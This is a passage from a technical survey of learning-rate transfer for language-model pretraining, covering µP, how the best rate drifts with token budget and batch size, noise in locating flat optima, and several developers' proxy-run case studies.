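Under µP's assumptions, a narrow proxy should show how sensitive a wider model is to the learning rate. If the number of steps stays the same while the width grows, training at each learning rate approaches a limit, so the whole curve of loss against learning rate settles, not just its lowest point. Consistent with this, Filatov and colleagues found that the shape of the curve hardly changed with width at a fixed token budget. Wortsman and colleagues' µP models did become more sensitive as they grew, but they also became deeper, and µP's rules for width do not cover changes in depth.

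Even if the curve of loss against learning rate settles as models get wider, it will be equally steep in the proxy and the target only if both are wide enough to be near the limit and train for the same number of steps. If the training budget grows in proportion to model size, the number of steps keeps growing, so there is no single curve to approach. Kalra and Barkeshli's experiment with weaker decay in wider models shows that the optimum can then stay nearly still while the curve around it changes shape. A developer therefore cannot infer from a stable optimum that missing it will raise the loss by the same amount in the larger model.

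The steepness of the valley also affects how far the optimum moves. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* derives a limit on the extra loss from using a narrow network's best rate on a very wide one, and the curvature is in the denominator. A parabola shows why. If a change in width tilts a parabola of curvature H by a small slope g per doubling of the learning rate, the optimum moves by g/H doublings, and staying at the old optimum raises the loss by g²/(2H). With a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.02, the optimum moves by half a doubling and the extra loss is 0.0025. Halving the curvature doubles both numbers, even though it halves the extra loss from a learning rate error of fixed size. A flat valley thus makes an imprecise choice from a coarse sweep less harmful, but it also lets small differences between the proxy and the target move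 the optimum further.

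## How the best learning rate moves with the token budget

A proxy's loss may hardly vary near its best learning rate, but the exact choice matters little for the large model only if the large model's optimum is close to the proxy's. µP can keep the optimum in place as a model gets wider, but longer training also moves it, and large models usually train on far more tokens than their proxies.

### The drift at a fixed batch size

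Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, measured how the best learning rate changes with the token budget in more than 250 runs. They trained GPT-3-style models with AdamW, used batches of about half a million tokens at every model size, and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. They estimated the best learning rate for each model and token budget by fitting a parabola.

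The best learning rate for every model fell as training got longer. For the smallest model, it was 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens, 0.00061 at 100 billion and 0.00021 at 400 billion. The decline was close to a power law, η* ∝ D^(−β), where η* is the best learning rate and D is the number of training tokens.

| Parameters | Longest token budget | Tokens per parameter at that budget | β |
|---|---|---|---|
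| 50 million | 800 billion | 16,000 | 0.70 |
| 125 million | 800 billion | 6,400 | 0.65 |
| 350 million | 400 billion | 1,140 | 0.38 |
| 760 million | 200 billion | 260 | 0.32 |
| 1.3 billion | 200 billion | 150 | 0.32 |
| 2.7 billion | 100 billion | 37 | 0.42 |

A joint fit to the three largest models gave β = 0.32, which Bjorck and colleagues recommend for models above 760 million parameters.

The two smallest models are about the size of a typical proxy, and their best learning rates moved roughly twice as fast. Saturation may explain this. Suppose a nearly converged model's excess loss is exp(−cηK) + bη, where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps. The first term is what remains unlearned, and the second is noise. The best rate is then ln(cK/b)/(cK), which falls almost as fast as 1/K. An exponent that climbs toward 1 could therefore indicate that a model is close to its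 lowest achievable loss. Bjorck and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the 350-million-parameter model shows little of this effect at over 1,000 tokens per parameter.

With µP, the best learning rate for the 50-million-parameter model still fell as the token budget grew. The best rate also fell when training made up to four passes over the same 25 billion tokens, just as it did with fresh text. A larger batch raised the best rate without visibly changing how fast it fell, though that check covered only two token budgets.

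Bjorck and colleagues also applied their method to Llama 1, which Meta trained with a peak rate of 0.0003. Sweeps on the 7-billion-parameter architecture at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens pointed to a best rate of 0.000115 for the full trillion tokens, so Meta's rate was about 2.6 times too high. They estimate from the parabola at 100 billion tokens that this raised the loss by at most 0.027. They call this an upper bound because their parabolas flattened as training got longer, a trend that agrees with *Time Transfer*.

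The 0.027 implies a curvature of about 0.028 at 100 billion tokens. The published losses for the 350-million-parameter model give about 0.015 at the same token budget. So the larger model had the steeper curve at a fixed budget, as in Wortsman and colleagues' sweep. But its batches were eight times as large, so it took an eighth as many steps, and that alone might explain the difference.

### A third or a half

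Two later studies found almost the same exponent in quite different setups. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports 0.32 for its 208-million-parameter model between 10.4 billion and 166.4 billion tokens. When the team left out one token budget and predicted its optimum from the other four, the average error was 1.5 percent. MuonH stops the main weight matrices from growing, so their growth cannot explain why the optimum moves.

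Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, studied an architecture that rescales its weights and internal signals to a standard length and needs neither weight decay nor warm-up. At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate fell roughly as the token budget to the power −1/3. They found an exponent of −1/2 too steep.

The exponent of 1/2 comes from *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025), which approximates training by a stochastic differential equation, combining steady movement with random jitter. When noise dominates the gradient, each AdamW step is a random move of about η, the learning rate, plus a much smaller move of ηg/σ in a consistent direction, where g is the true gradient and σ the size of the noise. Over K steps, the random moves add up to about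 η√K and the consistent ones to ηKg/σ. If η shrinks as 1/√K, the total random movement stays the same while the consistent movement grows as √K.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues hypothesize that the best learning rate η falls as the token budget D grows, following η ∝ √(B/D), where B is the batch size. Their rule also scales weight decay by the same factor, which keeps the total decay over a run constant, and lengthens AdamW's running averages in proportion to the number of steps.

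Their experiments support the rule over the range they tested. At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√K, and it hardly changed when all the extra tokens went into larger batches. They regard their exponent as compatible with Bjorck and colleagues' range of 0.3 to 0.7. However, those values cluster between 0.32 and 0.42 for the larger models and near 0.7 for the small ones, rather than scattering around 0.5.

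The largest transfer test went from 1.6 billion to 26 billion tokens, a factor of 16. Over that range, exponents of 0.32 and 0.5 give learning rates that differ by a factor of only 1.6. With a curvature of 0.02, using the wrong exponent would add about 0.005 to the loss, so a good result at 26 billion tokens is weak evidence for either exponent.

The hypersphere paper suggests that the exponent of 0.32 may be universal. That seems unlikely, since Filatov and colleagues measured 0.56 ± 0.05 for the Scion optimizer at a fixed batch size. Theory does not require a universal exponent either. The simplest formula for a fixed batch size gives 1/2, and its power-law version gives smaller exponents for harder tasks.

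The learning rate schedule may also affect the exponent. Filatov and colleagues held the learning rate constant, while the studies that found an exponent of about a third used a decay. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used only cosine schedules in their transfer experiments, but they also compared 4,842 stepwise schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. If the best shape changes with training length, the exponent for the peak learning rate depends on which shape a team has fixed.

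### From 2 billion tokens to 10 trillion

Suppose a developer tunes the learning rate on a proxy trained on 2 billion tokens, then trains the large model on 10 trillion, 5,000 times as many, with the same batch size. The table shows how much too high the proxy's best rate would be for the large model, ignoring any effect of model size.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Proxy's rate is too high by |
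|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | AdamW above 760 million parameters; MuonH | 15 times |
| 1/3 | Normalized transformers | 17 times |
| 0.5 | Stochastic-differential-equation rule | 71 times |
| 0.70 | AdamW at 50 million parameters | 400 times |

A proxy rate of 0.003 would have to fall to about 0.0002 under the first exponent and 0.00004 under the third. Leaving it at 0.003 would make it too high by at least four doublings, which could easily exceed the target's stability limit. Correcting it with the wrong one of those two exponents would leave it off by a factor of 4.6, which adds 0.05 to the loss on a parabola with a curvature of 0.02.

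The last row shows a different mistake, in which a developer carefully measures the drift on a 50-million-parameter proxy, finds an exponent of 0.70, and applies it to a large model whose real exponent is 0.32. The resulting learning rate would be 26 times too low.

None of these studies measured the drift over a range close to 5,000-fold. Bjorck and colleagues' longest series covers a factor of 32, and Filatov and colleagues' covers a factor of 64. Extrapolation works reasonably well over shorter ranges. Bjorck and colleagues used the 50-million-parameter model's best rates at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens to predict its best rate at up to 800 billion, and their predictions were within about 15 percent. One such prediction for the 125-million-parameter model was a third too high.

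Training the proxy for longer makes the correction depend less on the exponent. From 100 billion tokens to 10 trillion, the correction is a factor of 4.4 with an exponent of 0.32 and 10 with an exponent of 0.5, so the two corrections differ by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4.6.

### Why Step Law's best rate rises

The formulas that Li and colleagues fitted to their grid, which they call Step Law, seem to contradict all of this:

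η* = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

B* = 0.58 · D^0.571

N is the number of parameters outside the embedding layer, and B* is the best batch size in tokens. More data raises the best learning rate.

However, Step Law describes the best combination of learning rate and batch size, and its recommended batch grows with the data. Between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens, the batch grows about 9-fold, from 0.12 million to 1.1 million tokens, so the number of steps grows only about 5-fold. In the fixed-batch experiments, the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of tokens.

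A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that the best learning rate for a given batch size is

η* ∝ B^a · D^(−b)

and that the batch grows as B ∝ D^g. Substituting the second into the first gives

η* ∝ D^(ag − b)

The best rate therefore rises with the token budget if g is larger than b/a. With the square-root rule for batch size (a = 0.5) and b = 0.32, the threshold is 0.64. Step Law's g of 0.571 is slightly below that, so the best rate falls slowly as the budget grows, with a net exponent of 0.5 × 0.571 − 0.32 = −0.03.

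So the growing batch cancels almost all of the decline, but that is a little less than half of the change needed to move the exponent from −0.32 to +0.307. Reaching +0.307 would require a to be about 1.1, which makes the learning rate roughly proportional to batch size. That is the usual rule for plain SGD, not for AdamW. With b = 0.5, the mismatch is larger, and the net exponent is −0.21.

Shulgin and colleagues also conclude that Step Law conflicts with their theory, in which the best learning rate falls as D^(−1/4) when the batch size grows at its ideal pace. They suggest that the conflict could come from how the experiments scaled the batch size, from unrealistic assumptions about gradient noise, or from a loose bound.

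In other measurements, the best learning rate fell with the token budget in one case and rose in another. Filatov and colleagues estimated all three exponents for Scion as a = 0.62, b = 0.56 and g = 0.45, which means the best rate falls as D^−0.28. They describe this as consistent with Step Law, but Step Law's exponent has the opposite sign. Shulgin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of diffusion language models by Dimitri von Rütte and colleagues, in which the batch size grew as D^0.82 and the best rate rose as D^0.28. The square-root rule with b = 0.32 also predicts a rise there, but only as D^0.09.

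The end of the schedule may account for some of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 in every run, regardless of the peak. Bjorck's and Shigida's teams stopped at a tenth of the peak, so a high peak also meant a high final rate, which keeps the loss from settling. Li and colleagues compared the two endings on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens, and the best peak rate was lower when the schedule ended at a tenth of the peak. This would make the best rate fall faster with the token budget if the difference grows in longer runs, where less of the loss remains to be learned and leftover noise matters more. But they compared the endings at one budget, so their result doesn't show whether the difference grows with the budget.

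The formulas disagree much less when tokens grow in proportion to the parameter count N. The best learning rate then falls as N^(−0.41) under Step Law and as N^(−0.36) under Porian and colleagues' formula. Bjorck and colleagues' joint fit, which has a separate factor of N^(−0.23), gives about N^(−0.26) with Step Law's batch sizes and the square-root rule. For a model 100 times larger, the best rate falls by factors of 6.5, 5.2 and 3.4, respectively.

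Step Law and the b = 0.32 estimate disagree widely about the proxy's learning rate when one model's token budget grows 5,000-fold. Step Law would increase the batch size 129-fold. At that batch size, the proxy's rate would be only 1.3 times too high according to b = 0.32 and the square-root rule, but 14 times too low according to Step Law. Step Law's longest runs had 100 billion tokens, so applying it to 10 trillion is a large extrapolation.

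### Step Law below 59 million parameters

Li and colleagues calibrated Step Law on models with 59 million to 1 billion parameters, but many proxies are smaller. Romanyukov and colleagues tested the law with 935 runs on much smaller models. Their main fit uses 815 of those runs, from four models with 0.25 million to 2 million parameters, trained on 4 to 600 tokens per parameter.

Step Law's learning rate was too high in all 25 combinations of model size and token budget in that fit, by a median factor of four and a range of 2.4 to 6.6. The average error fell from a factor of 5.0 for the smallest model to 3.3 for the largest.

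Power laws still described the optima well, though with different exponents, and the best batch size again depended on the number of tokens but not on the number of parameters.

| Relationship | Step Law | New fit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and parameters | −0.713 | −0.508 | −0.606 to −0.410 |
| Learning rate and tokens | 0.307 | 0.238 | 0.159 to 0.300 |
| Batch size and tokens | 0.571 | 0.931 | 0.860 to 0.994 |

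The exponent linking the learning rate to tokens is the least certain of the three. It varied from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on which runs the team included, so these data do not show that it differs from Step Law's.

In these models, larger batches can explain most or all of the rise in the best learning rate. The best batch size is almost proportional to the token budget, so the number of steps grows much more slowly than the budget. For the 2-million-parameter model, the token budget grew 64-fold, while the number of steps at the best batch size rose only from about 8,200 to 11,500. With b = 0.32, the predicted net exponent is +0.15 under the square-root rule and +0.26 with Filatov and colleagues' value of a. The measured exponent, 0.238, lies between them.

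The experiment was narrow. It used only one random seed, so the intervals reflect differences between combinations, not variation between repeated runs. The synthetic stories came from the TinyStories dataset. The vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, compared with 65,536 in Li and colleagues' models, and the warm-up also differed from theirs.

Those differences may have caused part of the fourfold error. If model size alone had caused it, the new formula should match Step Law at 59 million parameters, where Li and colleagues have data. But for a model of that size trained on 2 billion tokens, the new formula gives half of Step Law's rate, though this is an extrapolation to a model 30 times larger than any used to fit the formula. Even so, Romanyukov and colleagues' rough advice to divide Step Law's rate by four is hard to justify for a 50-million-parameter proxy trained on web text.

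### Finding the lowest point of a flat curve

All of these exponents depend on locating optima accurately, which is harder when the curve is flat. At Li and colleagues' main test point, the settings that Step Law predicted came within 0.09 percent of the best loss in the grid, or about 0.002 at a loss of 2.2. With a curvature of 0.02, a learning rate that is off by about a third raises the loss by the same amount, so a formula's settings can nearly match the best loss even if its learning rate is noticeably off.

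Noise makes this worse in proportion to the flatness. If a developer fits a parabola to five runs, each at twice the learning rate of the last and centered near the optimum, the typical error in its location is

σ/(√10 · H) doublings

where σ is the random variation between runs and H is the curvature. With σ = 0.003, the error is about 3 percent for a curvature of 0.02 and 14 percent for a curvature of 0.005. In the strongest cases in *Time Transfer*, 16 times as many tokens flattened the curve by about that much.

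An error of 14 percent would do little harm on its own, adding only 0.0004 to the loss on a target with a curvature of 0.02. It matters more when a developer uses several such optima to estimate a trend. Suppose the proxy runs cover 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens, and the developer fits a straight line to the three optima on logarithmic axes and extends it to 10 trillion. The target is more than 11 doublings beyond the middle budget, so the extrapolation multiplies the typical error by about eight.

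| Proxy's curvature | Error in each optimum | Error at 10 trillion tokens | Loss added to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 30% | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 14% | 2.9 times | 0.023 |

Noise in the flatter proxy's optimum adds 16 times as much excess loss to the target, even though that proxy appears less sensitive to the learning rate. If the target's best loss is 2.1, an excess of 0.023 is equivalent to 64 to 109 percent more compute under the assumptions used earlier.

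The measured best learning rate can move irregularly as the token budget grows. For Romanyukov and colleagues' model with 1 million parameters, it was 0.0084 at 134 million tokens, 0.0059 at 268 million and 0.0137 at 537 million. Their fitted trend predicts a steady rise of 18 percent per doubling. The best batch size also jumped between the last two budgets, which explains part of the increase in learning rate but not the earlier fall.

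Long training does not always make the optimum hard to find, however. Bjorck and colleagues repeated a sweep of three learning rates with three seeds, training their 350-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or 286 tokens per parameter. The estimated optima were 0.00058, 0.00058 and 0.00055, because the losses varied by only about 0.001 between seeds. The denser sweep at the same budget gave about 0.00051, so the choice of learning rates affected the estimate more than the seed did.

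Filatov and colleagues found that the learning rate with the lowest measured loss was too noisy to rely on, so they fitted a curve through the whole sweep. Another remedy is to take the exponent from published work and use the proxy only to set the starting point. The noise then carries over to the target without being multiplied. However, any error in the exponent also affects the target, and over this range exponents of 0.32 and 0.5 predict learning rates that differ by a factor of 4.6.

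Spreading the proxy budgets further apart, to 2, 16 and 128 billion tokens, also helps because the extrapolation then multiplies the error by about 2.3 instead of eight. But the longest runs need 16 times as much compute as before, and if the curve keeps flattening, their optima are the hardest to locate.

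## Proxy runs behind large models and data choices

Several developers have published how they used proxy runs to choose a large model's learning rate. Most trained the large model only once, so their reports are good evidence of how they chose the rate but much weaker evidence of how good the choice was.

### A learning rate for 10 trillion tokens

Kakao, a South Korean internet company, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion active per token, on 10 trillion tokens. *Let's Scale Step by Step* describes how the team chose the learning rate. They used µP to transfer the rate from a narrow proxy to the wide target model, and a fitted line to extrapolate it from short training runs to long ones.

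The proxy had 3.3 billion active parameters, with the same 62 layers as the target but a quarter of the width. The team trained it at five learning rates for about 500 billion tokens each. They held the rate constant after warm-up and never decayed it, so each run could supply losses for many token budgets.

The team merged checkpoints to reduce noise the way a learning rate decay does. After every 2 billion tokens, they multiplied the running average of the weights by 0.6 and added 0.4 times the current weights. This removes about as much independent noise as a plain average of four checkpoints.

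Every 10 billion tokens, the team measured the validation loss of the merged models and fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of the learning rate. The lowest point of each parabola gave the best rate for that token budget. They then fitted a straight line to these best rates on logarithmic axes and extended it to 10 trillion tokens, which gave a learning rate of 0.000385. The line uses only budgets from 255 billion to 502 billion tokens, because the team had quadrupled the batch size after 200 billion and wanted training to settle first.

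The team says the final run used 98 times as much compute as the proxy runs. The usual estimate, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives a ratio of about 21.

The line fits well, but its R² of 0.95 overstates how reliable it is, because all the points come from the same five runs and share the same errors. The points also span only one doubling of the token budget, while the extrapolation covers more than four doublings.

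The team tested the method by fitting the line to budgets up to about 350 billion tokens and predicting the best rate at five budgets near 500 billion. All five predictions were 3 to 6 percent too high, which suggests that the line was not steep enough. Extended to 10 trillion tokens, this line gives a rate of about 0.00051, a third more than the rate the team used. If the target's loss curve is close to a parabola with a curvature of 0.02, a difference of that size hardly matters, because it adds less than 0.002 to the loss.

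The team's evidence on steepness comes from the smaller pair of models described earlier, whose parabolas had similar curvature at 40 to 100 billion tokens. This supports using a proxy to estimate a wider model's sensitivity at the same token budget and depth. But the final model was four times as wide as its proxy and trained on 20 times as many tokens, and nobody has measured its learning-rate curve.

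The final run had no loss spikes, and the model scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, than two comparable open models that had used similar or more compute. So the learning rate was below the stability limit and not so low that it ruined the model. But one run cannot show that the rate was close to the best. A rate half or twice the best one would add about 0.01 to the loss, too little to detect in a comparison with models that differ in data and architecture. The team acknowledges that a full-scale sweep was not feasible.

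### Other developers' predictions

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, which builds coding models, describes a similar procedure without µP. Poolside swept six learning rates on four mixture-of-experts models with 0.3 billion to 2.2 billion active parameters. The token budgets ran from 30 billion to 480 billion, and Poolside measured every loss after decaying the learning rate. A formula fitted to the best rates gave about 0.00055 for Laguna XS.2, which has 3 billion active parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Poolside used 0.0005 to leave a small safety margin. On a parabola with a curvature of 0.02, the lower rate raises the loss by only about 0.0002.

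Poolside excluded parabolas too flat to locate their minimum reliably from the fit. In the units used here, the cutoff is a curvature of about 0.012. A curve with Fong and colleagues' shared curvature of 0.018 would pass, but one with half that curvature would not. This is sensible, but it means the formula is based on the proxies most sensitive to the learning rate.

Training went smoothly, but Poolside did not sweep the learning rate at full scale either. As a check, the team applied the formula to Kimi K2 and got 0.00035, whereas Kimi K2's developers had used 0.0002. Poolside calls this comparison only suggestive, and nobody knows whether 0.0002 was the best rate for that model.

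The same formula gives about 0.00038 for Kakao's target, almost exactly the rate that Kakao chose, but the two methods differ by a factor of four for many of the target's hidden weight matrices. Under µP, those matrices train at a quarter of the stated rate, or about 0.0001, while Poolside's formula gives a rate to use without that division.

A formula for the best learning rate also doesn't predict whether training will be stable at that rate. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with about 3 billion active parameters trained on 17.5 trillion tokens. The outputs of the model's mixture-of-experts layers grew unstably at the learning rate that Yandex's scaling-law experiments had predicted. Yandex kept the rate and added a loss term that penalizes this growth.

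In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of setting the learning rate on large target models. They trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with a learning rate from a fitted formula and once with settings transferred by µP. The fitted rate gave better benchmark scores at both sizes. For the smaller model, the difference after a final learning-rate decay was 1.3 percentage points on an English test and 2.2 on a Chinese one. The two versions also differed in initialization and per-layer rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much a wrong learning rate lowers scores.

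### A prediction that missed

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, a platform for testing model architectures, checked a prediction with a direct sweep. They trained many small models at five compute budgets and fitted a formula for the loss as a function of model size, tokens, learning rate and batch size. They then trained a model with about a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens at several learning rates. These are the results for a batch of 4 million tokens:

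| Learning rate | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 2.514 | 2.512 |
| 0.001 | 2.514 | 2.506 |
| 0.002 | 2.519 | 2.493 |
| 0.003 | 2.526 | 2.488 |
| 0.004 | 2.533 | 2.494 |
| 0.005 | 2.540 | 2.497 |

The formula predicted a best learning rate of about 0.0008, but the best measured rate was 0.003. The team notes that all the runs ended within 1 percent of the lowest loss, but using the predicted rate would still have added 0.024 to the loss. Offsetting that increase would take 26 to 41 percent more compute, given the irreducible loss of 1.8 and the two scaling exponents assumed earlier.

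The formula from the small runs also predicted less than half the learning-rate sensitivity measured in the longer run. It implies a curvature of about 0.006 for this model and token budget, while a parabola fitted to the six measured losses has a curvature of about 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.003.

In the formula, curvature falls as models grow and as training gets longer, the same direction that Porian's and Filatov's teams found. The formula gives this model a curvature of roughly 0.011 at about 10 tokens per parameter, the longest it was trained in the original runs. The sweep at 130 tokens per parameter did not find a lower curvature. One sweep with a different warm-up is not enough to disprove the trend, but it is a reason not to assume that curvature keeps falling far beyond the data.

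In the sweep, runs with lower learning rates had lower loss while the rate was still constant, but after the decay the run at 0.003 was the best. A developer who compares runs before the decay may therefore choose too low a rate. Kakao merges checkpoints to avoid this problem, and its team cites earlier work in which averaging the weights did about as well as a cosine decay when batches were large.

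The direct search, including a later stage that trained the model on longer documents, took about 11 times as much compute as one run of both stages.

The proxies in these projects all trained for fewer tokens per parameter than their targets. For mixture-of-experts models, the table counts only active parameters.

| Project | Proxies' tokens per parameter | Target's tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
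| Kakao | 77 to 152 | 590 |
| Poolside | 14 to 1,600 | 10,000 |
| ArchSpace | about 10 | about 130 |

Wortsman and colleagues did the reverse, training their smallest models longest for their size. Developers who follow current practice are less likely to be misled by a converged proxy. Their greater risk is extrapolating over a long range of token budgets.

### When the learning rate decides which dataset looks best

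Developers also use proxies to choose training data. A data team trains the same small model on each candidate dataset with the same settings, and recommends the dataset that gives the lowest loss. Another team then tunes the large model's settings for that dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows that this procedure can fail because of the proxy's learning rate.

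In one test, researchers trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a public web dataset and on a version with more of its repetitive documents removed. The original dataset looked better at one learning rate, and the filtered version looked better at a slightly higher one. Both rates were in the range practitioners normally use, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

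The main experiment compared 23 datasets. Ten were mixtures of sources from one large collection, three were well-known web datasets, six mixed higher- and lower-quality pages in different proportions, and four varied how strictly the team removed repetitive documents. The three proxy models had 70 million to 125 million parameters, and the two target models had 774 million and 1 billion. The team tuned each target for each dataset over a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

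The team measured agreement with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. At standard learning rates, 0.0003 for two of the proxies and 0.001 for the third, the correlation with the tuned 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75. At rates well below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three proxies. Choosing data with a standard-rate proxy could leave the target's loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset.

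A single step of training suggests why small rates help. For a step with learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

−ηa + ½η²b

where a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the gradient of the validation loss, and b measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Suppose that one dataset has a = 1 and b = 10, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At η = 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more. At η = 0.05, the second does. With a small enough learning rate, only a matters, and the team found that proxies and targets rank datasets by a in nearly the same order.

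They also prove a theorem for random-feature models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output weights are trained. If the model is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two datasets will, with high probability, rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide model, which stands in for a large, well-tuned target.

The theorem supports the method less directly than it seems to. Its proof requires enough training steps for the model to come close to its best solution, even at the small learning rate, and the real proxies did not get that far. At a rate of 0.000001, AdamW can move a parameter by only about 0.01 over the 11,000 steps that the 70-million-parameter proxy took. The one-step argument describes these barely trained models better. To test it directly, the team added up the gradient alignment over a proxy's first 2,000 steps.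 The resulting ranking correlated at about 0.88 with the tuned target's, even at learning rates where the correlation for the ranking by the proxy's own loss had fallen below 0.4.

The reversals at standard rates show that ordinary proxies are not robust to the learning rate. Suppose two datasets give loss curves with the same curvature H, but their best learning rates are δ doublings apart. Doubling the learning rate then changes the gap between their losses by H × δ. A proxy that ended at the same loss whatever its learning rate would have H close to zero, so the gap would hardly change and the ranking would stay the same. With H = 0.02 and δ = 0.5, each doubling shifts the gap by 0.01, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two datasets with similar losses.

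This result fits Porian and colleagues' finding that small models are sensitive at 20 tokens per parameter, but it doesn't measure the curvature, because rankings also depend on how close the candidates are. In a reduced test with 14 datasets, proxies trained with small learning rates on up to 160 tokens per parameter still gave correlations above 0.85. That supports using small rates to choose data, but it doesn't establish that long training makes ordinary rates safe.

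A proxy trained at a tiny learning rate is useful only for comparing datasets, not for finding the best learning rate for the target model.

### Choosing the proxy's budget

To choose the target's learning rate, a developer should train the proxy on several widely spaced token budgets. A reasonable plan is to start near 20 tokens per parameter and multiply by four each time. Kakao's range of one doubling was too narrow to estimate the slope well, even with many points. If the target's learning rate will decay, at least some of the proxy runs need a decay too, to check whether the best rate changes.

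A proxy's training budget is too long for its size when the curve becomes so flat that random variation between runs begins to obscure the minimum. This happens when the curvature falls to around Poolside's cutoff. The remedy is a larger proxy or more seeds, since training longer may flatten the curve further. A developer can drop the flat curves when locating the optimum, but has to keep them when estimating sensitivity.

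The range of learning rates should be wide enough that the best rate is never at the edge. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) uses ten rates, each double the last, covering a 512-fold range. A grid like this can also locate the stability limit.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the final loss of every run, including those that diverged, because readers can then calculate whatever measure of sensitivity they prefer. Along with the losses, they need:

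- the number of tokens and steps, the batch size, the warm-up and the decay
- the number of parameters, and whether it includes the embedding and output layers
- any multipliers that give some layers a different learning rate
- the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed

A predicted learning rate should come with a range. Fong and colleagues calculated 68 percent intervals for their extrapolated rates by repeatedly refitting the formula to resampled errors. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) instead keeps every rate whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best and fits its formula to all of them. This avoids treating one noisy minimum as exact, but if the proxy's loss changes little with the learning rate, the range will be wide even when the large model is more sensitive.

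Developers should also convert excess losses into extra compute, because percentages of the total loss can make a costly error look harmless.

### Checking the target

A short sweep may be feasible even when a full one is impossible. Kakao could have trained the 155-billion-parameter model at three learning rates for 100 billion tokens each, using about 3 percent of the compute of the final run. The middle rate should be the proxy's best rate at 100 billion tokens, not the lower rate planned for 10 trillion. If the large model's best rate is different, the transfer across model sizes has failed, and the developer learns this before starting the long run.

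Spacing the three rates a factor of four apart, rather than two, reduces the standard error of the curvature from 0.007 to about 0.002 when random variation between runs is 0.003. If the highest rate diverges, the developer loses the curvature estimate but learns roughly where the stability limit is.

Short runs do not test the extrapolation to a longer token budget. To test it, the developer can refit the line without the proxy's longest budgets and compare the new prediction for the target with the original one, as the calculation with Kakao's numbers did. Either prediction is probably good enough if they differ by a third, but the proxy needs longer runs if they differ by a factor of four.

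Short runs also don't rule out problems that build up slowly, such as drifting output logits. In Poolside's larger model, Laguna M.1, the output logits drifted, and rounding errors then destabilized training until the team used higher precision for one calculation. Developers therefore need to track the attention logits, output logits and layer outputs throughout the main run, and to keep checkpoints so they can restart at a lower learning rate.
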